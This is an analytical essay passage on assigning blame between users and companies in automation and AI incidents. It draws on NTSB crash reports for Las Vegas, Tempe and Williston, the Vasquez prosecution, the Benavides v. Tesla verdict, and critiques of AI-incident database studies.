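A short timeline would be more informative than any of the labels. It would show when the other car began to merge, when the driver took over, what the software was about to do, what the driver did instead and when the impact occurred. It would then list the contributing factors (conditions that made the crash more likely or worse without being its main cause) and who identified them. Crash investigators such as the NTSB work roughly this way, but they examine very few of these events.

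### Why nobody can read the share of user errors off these databases

News coverage is an unreliable sample of incidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users and faulty systems each cause 100 incidents. Reporters cover 20 of the system failures but only 2 of the user errors, because a clerk misreading a screen is not very newsworthy. A database built from their articles would attribute 2 of 22 incidents, or 9%, to users, when the true share is 50%.

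Incident reports could undercount either user errors or system failures. Li and colleagues warn that sensational events such as deepfakes may be over-reported and that people may hide their unauthorised use of AI at work. An employee who has pasted a wrong figure from a chatbot into a report has good reason to correct it quietly. Companies also have little incentive to publish faults they find during design and testing, so some system failures may be missing.

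Report fields that allow only one cause create a separate problem, which better news coverage would not solve. If 20 of 100 incidents are due only to the user, 20 only to the system and 60 to both, then users contributed to 80. But labellers who must choose one main cause could report anywhere from 20 to 80 user errors, depending on how they treat the mixed cases. Several of the best-documented events had mixed causes, including Schwartz's brief, the TuSimple crash and the deleted database.

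Allowing several causes helps, but labellers still have to decide how far back to look. Li and colleagues looked for the technical or user issue that "most proximally" contributed to the harm, meaning the one closest to it. The last person to act is often the user. A manager who set an impossible quota months earlier is further from the harm, and so more likely to be left out of the record.

Evidence is often missing as well. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that many driver-assistance systems record little about whether they were on or what happened in a crash. Private individuals own most of these cars, so the manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner reports it. A manufacturer whose cars send data back automatically can therefore report more crashes than a competitor even if its cars are no more dangerous.

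For this reason NHTSA warns that its figures are not statistically representative. It also doesn't require companies to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the data. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticises the 2025 order for not meaningfully addressing under-reporting by companies.

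Missing data especially affects judgements about user error. Investigators can see a dented bumper, but they need a log to tell whether the driver pressed the brake before or after the car began to slow down.

The people who write incident reports have an interest in how others read them. A Waymo programme manager signed the form for the Mountain View crash, and the phrase "out of an abundance of caution" is the company's description of its own employee. The manager signed under penalty of perjury, which discourages outright lies but does much less to discourage favourable wording or leaving out how far away the other car was.

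NHTSA estimates that a federal crash report takes two hours of a company's time: one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a computer manager and a lawyer. The lawyer has an obvious reason to remove any admission of fault that the form doesn't require. A lawyer's involvement doesn't make a report false, and the penalties for an untruthful one can exceed $27,000 a day.

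Drivers also have an interest in the recorded cause, since they may be better off after a crash if the automation was on. The driver in the fatal Texas crash told police that it was. Companies have to report crashes on the basis of such allegations, even if they haven't checked them or disagree with them. Some crashes may therefore be in the federal data only because a driver said the automation was on.

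Several organisations and individuals asked NHTSA for more checks on what companies report. The agency refused, arguing that verification would delay reports it wants while the evidence is fresh. It compares the reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, and it investigates some crashes itself. This approach is sensible for an early-warning system, where a false alarm does little harm, but it makes the reports a weak basis for statistics on who was at fault.

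Since July 2026, a police officer in California who sees a self-driving car apparently break a traffic law can issue a notice of noncompliance. The company must send the notice to the state's DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a priority. Because these notices start outside the company, they could reveal some events that the company would have described differently, though an officer at the roadside can't see what the software was planning.

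A reliable estimate of user error would need a random sample of events, the logs for each one, and investigators who could name several causes and had no stake in the result. It would also need cases that ended without incident, including overrides that prevented a crash. When commenters proposed changes to the federal order in 2026, NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses or of successful interventions by the automation, because this reporting would add to companies' workload.

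## Who is responsible when the user made the last mistake

Even a complete and accurate timeline of an accident leaves open who should answer for it. When the last mistake was the user's, the case for holding the user responsible has three premises:

- The user had control of the system.
- The user could have prevented the harm.
- The user had accepted a duty to prevent it.

This argument is good because someone who agrees to watch a machine and can stop it but doesn't has let down whoever gets hurt. Waymo reasoned similarly when it blamed its test driver for the Mountain View crash.

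If all three premises are true, the user is responsible, but others may be too. A developer or deployer can also have control, the means to prevent the harm and a duty to use them. To blame only the user, one would have to show that every company involved lacked at least one of these.

### Control: Las Vegas, 2017

On 8 November 2017, a delivery truck backed into a small self-driving shuttle in downtown Las Vegas on the shuttle's first day of carrying the public there. Nobody was hurt. The French company Navya had built the shuttle, and the transport company Keolis ran it. The shuttle had no steering wheel, brake pedal or accelerator, but an attendant rode on board to supervise and intervene if necessary.

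According to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*, the shuttle detected the truck and slowed to stop about 3 metres away, as Navya had programmed it to. The attendant pressed an emergency stop button when the shuttle was already moving at less than 1 mph. He and the passengers waved at the truck driver, who kept reversing. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's front tyre hit it.

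The attendant needed a hand-held controller to sound the horn or move the shuttle, and it was in an enclosed space at one end of the cabin. He told investigators that he had considered switching to manual mode but had very little time, and that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which was also Keolis's policy. Yet when Keolis applied to import the shuttle, it told NHTSA that a trained driver would always be in a position to take control if needed.

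The attendant therefore had control on paper. In practice, he had a button that stopped a shuttle that was already stopping.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver backing into the alley and expecting the shuttle to stop far enough away. It named one contributing factor, the attendant's "not being in a position to take manual control". Keolis afterwards changed the position of the controller, though the NTSB's wording sounds like a criticism of the attendant. Attendants now had to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available.

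Sometimes the people nearest to a system cannot control it. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) discusses an incident in which an AI system made decisions about field work that engineers could not override. The engineers said that even "the automation team was unable to turn off the bot", so they can hardly be responsible for failing to stop it.

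### Prevention: Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had approached at 45 mph. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, she looked back at the road about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

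At 45 mph, a car covers about 20 metres in a second and needs nearly 30 metres to stop, even if the driver brakes hard at once. When Vasquez looked up, it was already too late for her to stop the car.

She might have done so earlier. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 113 metres away. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked hard would have stopped within about 60 metres. An attentive driver could therefore have noticed Herzberg up to 2.6 seconds later than the software did and still have avoided her. (This assumes that a person could see her from that distance at night. The road had street lighting, but Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere".)

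Uber could have prevented the crash too. Its software tracked Herzberg but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. When the software determined that a collision was imminent, Uber's design did not allow emergency braking and relied on the safety driver to act.

Relying on a human is reasonable only if the human is watching. Uber had a camera pointing into the car, but the NTSB found that Uber's oversight of its safety drivers was ineffective and that it had no adequate way of dealing with "automation complacency", in which people stop watching a system because it usually works.

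### Duty: Williston, 2016

Vasquez had a clear duty because Uber employed her to watch the road. Car owners take on a similar duty less formally, through a driving licence and the warnings that come with the car.

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S near Williston, Florida. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof, and the driver died. He had set Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, to 74 mph. Neither he nor the car applied the brakes. His hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he used Autopilot, according to EHS Today's article *NTSB*.

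The driver had a duty to watch the road, and Tesla had given him guidance and warnings. But Tesla had built a car that kept steering while he hardly touched the wheel. In its report *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, the NTSB found that Autopilot's design contributed to his over-reliance because it let him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system contrary to Tesla's guidance.

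Both the driver and Tesla had a duty. A company can't claim that a rule in its manual is enough if it sells a car that lets drivers ignore that rule for half an hour.

The duty premise is weakest for members of the public who ask a chatbot about their health. Accepting the terms of use doesn't teach anyone to describe symptoms as a doctor would. The participant in the Oxford trial who left out that a headache had come on suddenly had made no commitment to give a fuller description. In real life, that omission would have endangered the user more than anyone else.

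### The moral crumple zone

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described a "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the human nearest to an automated system takes the blame when the system fails, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the technology, and the company behind it, at the human's expense.

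Elish argues that as automation takes over more of the work, people still think the operator is in charge, so responsibility stays with the operator after much of the control has moved to the machine and its designers. The argument doesn't depend on companies lying about accidents.

The idea only partly fits the crashes above. The Las Vegas attendant had little control, but police cited the truck driver for backing into a one-way alley. In Tempe, the safety driver did take much of the blame, but she also had a steering wheel, a brake and probably several seconds to react.

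Elish's supporters could reply that Vasquez had less control than it seems, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs them. That is a fair defence of someone whose attention drifts after hours of uneventful driving, but it is less convincing here because the car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes and the NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

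Safety engineers similarly treat an error as a result to be explained, so they think an investigator who stops at "human error" has stopped too early. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues describe this approach as looking for the decisions by designers and organisations that made harm likely, instead of blaming individual workers. The designers may have failed to communicate what the system could do, or the system may have behaved in a way that workers did not expect. In a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, a small mismatch can grow into a serious incident.

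If TuSimple had responded to its truck crash by dismissing the two people in the cab and changing nothing else, the next crew could also have forgotten to reboot the system, and the truck could have executed another old command.

But explaining an error doesn't excuse it. Managers' and engineers' decisions have causes too, such as a tight budget or a deadline from above. If having a cause were enough to clear the user, it would also clear the company. Only certain causes can excuse a person, such as a display that gave them false information or a quota that left no time to check.

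### Does excusing users make them careless?

One reply to Elish and the safety engineers is that users will take less care if they expect someone else to be blamed. A lawyer who could avoid any penalty by blaming ChatGPT would have less reason to look up the cases. Courts have not accepted that excuse and continue to sanction lawyers for invented citations.

The threat of punishment works best on deliberate choices. It might persuade a lawyer to check every citation, but a nurse who types 51 instead of 15 did not choose to. She may be more careful for a while, but even careful people make slips. Expecting punishment also gives her a reason to hide the mistake, and then nobody learns that the keypad makes such slips easy.

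Blame also affects how much care companies take. A developer that is never held responsible for user errors has little reason to add checks that would catch them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nurses using a dosing app enter a weight in the wrong unit 20 times a year. The threat of discipline might prevent 10 of those errors, while a check that flags implausible weights might catch 18, even if the nurses are no more careful than before.

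Professionals nevertheless have a stronger duty to check than other users, because people depend on them to do it. Most clients can't tell whether a precedent supports their case, so they pay a lawyer who can. If the lawyer files the AI's answer unread, nobody has checked it, but the court and the client will assume the lawyer did. The same goes for a doctor who passes on a chatbot's diagnosis without checking it.

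This duty covers only the checks a professional can make, so a radiologist who honestly misjudges a mammogram deserves less blame than a lawyer who never looks up a citation.

### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB avoids the question of blame. It states in its Las Vegas report that it "does not assign fault or blame" and that its purpose is to improve safety. Federal law also bars people from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. What it does is separate the probable cause of a crash from the factors that contributed to it:

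| Crash | Probable cause | Contributing factors |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | The truck driver failed to yield, and the car driver was inattentive because of over-reliance | Autopilot's design, which contributed to the over-reliance |
| Las Vegas, 2017 | The truck driver backed into an alley and expected the shuttle to stop far enough away | The attendant was not in a position to take manual control |
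| Tempe, 2018 | The safety driver failed to watch the road and the automation because of her phone | Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight of drivers and handling of complacency; the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk; Arizona's weak oversight of testing |

In all three crashes, the probable cause is what people on the road did, while the decisions of companies and regulators either are contributing factors or led to them. Anyone who reads only the probable cause will therefore find human error every time. EHS Today, in its headline on Williston, attributed the crash to "Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation", although the article also mentioned Autopilot's design.

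A contributing factor can be a major one. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB addressed two recommendations to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to an association of motor vehicle administrators and one to Uber. It asked for measures such as better plans for dealing with inattentive safety drivers, which could prevent another crash whoever is at the wheel.

The NTSB can also judge a similar design differently after a later crash. In Williston, it had linked Autopilot's design only to the driver's over-reliance. In 2019, another Tesla went under a trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and its driver died. This time the NTSB found that Autopilot's design contributed to the crash itself, as did Tesla's failure to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for. By then, Tesla had more reason to expect that a driver would stop watching the road.

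### The prosecution in Tempe

Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges against Uber as a corporation but later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If she completed probation, the court could reclassify the offence as a misdemeanour.

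The two sides disagreed about what she had been looking at. The authorities said that she was streaming *The Voice* on a phone. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee. The NTSB had attributed her distraction to her personal phone, which it said was near the bottom of the centre console. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide between these accounts.

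The difference matters for Uber's share of the responsibility. If Vasquez was watching television, her conduct was a violation rather than a user error in the strict sense. If she was reading work messages, she still should have been watching the road, but her employer's software was distracting her.

The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber should have put a second employee in the car, and that without one a crash was bound to happen eventually. Both could be right. A second employee might have noticed Herzberg or told Vasquez to look up, but Vasquez already knew she was supposed to watch the road.

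A criminal court can consider shared fault when it sets a sentence, but it can't punish a company that hasn't been charged. Prosecutors had not charged Uber, so the court could punish only Vasquez.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide responsibility. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. According to a pre-trial opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the SUV struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

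The plaintiffs claimed that Autopilot's design was defective and Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla answered that McGee alone had caused the collision. According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, a summary for law students, Tesla also pointed to its manual and on-screen prompts, which told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be prepared to override Autopilot at any time. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) notes that Tesla also made bold claims when describing Autopilot.

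In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It awarded the following damages:

| | Full award | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

Tesla owes only its share of the compensation but all of the punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant's conduct. It therefore has to pay about three-quarters of the total, though it bears a third of the responsibility.

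The percentages are the jury's judgement, and another jury might have split the fault evenly. Each 10-point change would move about $13 million of compensation from one side to the other.

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that Tesla's "blame the driver" strategy may no longer work with juries. This jury did mostly blame the driver, but it rejected Tesla's claim that only the driver was at fault.

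Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and several groups filed briefs supporting the company on 9 July.

The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This doesn't follow, because a defendant can contribute less to a crash and still behave worse. If a mechanic knowingly fits faulty brakes to a car and the driver crashes while looking at the radio, a jury could give the driver most of the responsibility and still want to punish the mechanic. The foundation's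 claim that Tesla did nothing reprehensible is a better argument, since it addresses Tesla's conduct directly.

A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects to making carmakers liable for leaving out features that are not standard in the industry. Carmakers do need to know in advance what the law requires. But if industry practice were the only test, no carmaker would be liable for leaving out a safeguard that its competitors also left out.

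Florida's attorney general, with those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That would be about $128 million if "compensation" means only Tesla's share. Three times the full compensation would be more than the jury awarded. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

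### A study that attributes most incidents to design

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues studied many workplace incidents and linked 83% of them to a mismatch between how an AI system behaved and what workers needed from it. They attributed the mismatch to developers in 74% of the affected tasks.

The researchers used a language model, GPT-5, to pick out the 286 workplace incidents among 1,256 entries in the AI Incident Database. They also surveyed 202 workers and 197 developers about what AI should be like for particular tasks, using 12 pairs of opposite traits. For example, the survey asked people who knew the task of drafting a legal case whether an AI system should be imaginative or practical.

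The language model then read the news coverage of each incident and identified which of the surveyed tasks the AI had been doing. It found matching tasks in 214 incidents. For each task, it judged whether the AI had shown the opposite of a trait that workers preferred, and whether the preferred trait would have prevented the incident. If so, the researchers counted the mismatch as a cause, which they did in 179 of the 214 incidents.

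Some incidents involved several tasks, so the 179 incidents contained 378 mismatched tasks. The researchers attributed a task to developers if the developers in the survey had preferred the trait that workers did not want. They report that 74% of the tasks were attributed to developers, but their counts, 293 out of 378, give 78%.

Lawyers in the survey wanted a practical system for legal research. But one South African legal team used a tool called Legal Genius, which invented case law that ended up in an urgent court filing.

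That example shows a problem with the method, because calling a tool that invents cases "imaginative" just restates the failure, and the incident would not have happened without the failure. The most common mismatch, in 59% of the mismatched tasks, was an AI that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". Almost any wrong answer is imprecise, so a system that made an ordinary mistake could easily count as mismatched.

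The study also has no comparison group. To show that mismatches cause incidents, researchers would need to know how common mismatches are when nothing goes wrong. If 83% of uneventful uses of AI at work also had a mismatch, finding the same rate among incidents would not be evidence that mismatches cause them.

The attribution to developers is even less direct, because the developers who answered the survey did not necessarily build the systems in the incidents. Their preferences may show how developers tend to think about a task, but they don't show that anyone at Legal Genius deliberately chose imagination over accuracy.

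De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't definitively establish causation and that other factors may have contributed. They had human reviewers check the language model's trait labels on 100 incidents, and the reviewers closely agreed with the labels. This shows that people and the model read the news stories the same way, but both will miss why a system failed if the story leaves it out.

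The researchers also didn't measure what users did wrong, so the 83% could include many incidents in which the user was also at fault. The study is more useful as a list of complaints for developers to investigate. For instance, human resources staff wanted systems that explained their decisions, but the systems in the incidents were often fast and gave no explanation.

### How seldom companies respond

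Dividing responsibility fairly is hard without an account from the companies involved, and the public record rarely contains one. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Only 48 (5%) had a public response tagged by the database's editors. Since 2023, when the editors began looking for official responses from developers and deployers, 5.8% of new incidents have had one.

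Richards and colleagues found that companies did not respond more often when their identities were widely known. Many incidents in which a major technology company had both developed and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses. Demand for a response and for new laws was greatest after incidents whose makers were unknown, mostly deepfakes.

There is tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get fuller responses than individual users do, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. A user who made the last mistake may therefore struggle to find out what the system did beforehand.

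These figures probably understate how often companies respond. The database relies on people to submit reports, and a company may apologise to a victim privately, settle a claim or give its account in court. Silence also isn't evidence of guilt, because lawyers often advise companies to say nothing while a lawsuit is possible. A company that does respond may blame the user, as Waymo did after the Mountain View crash.
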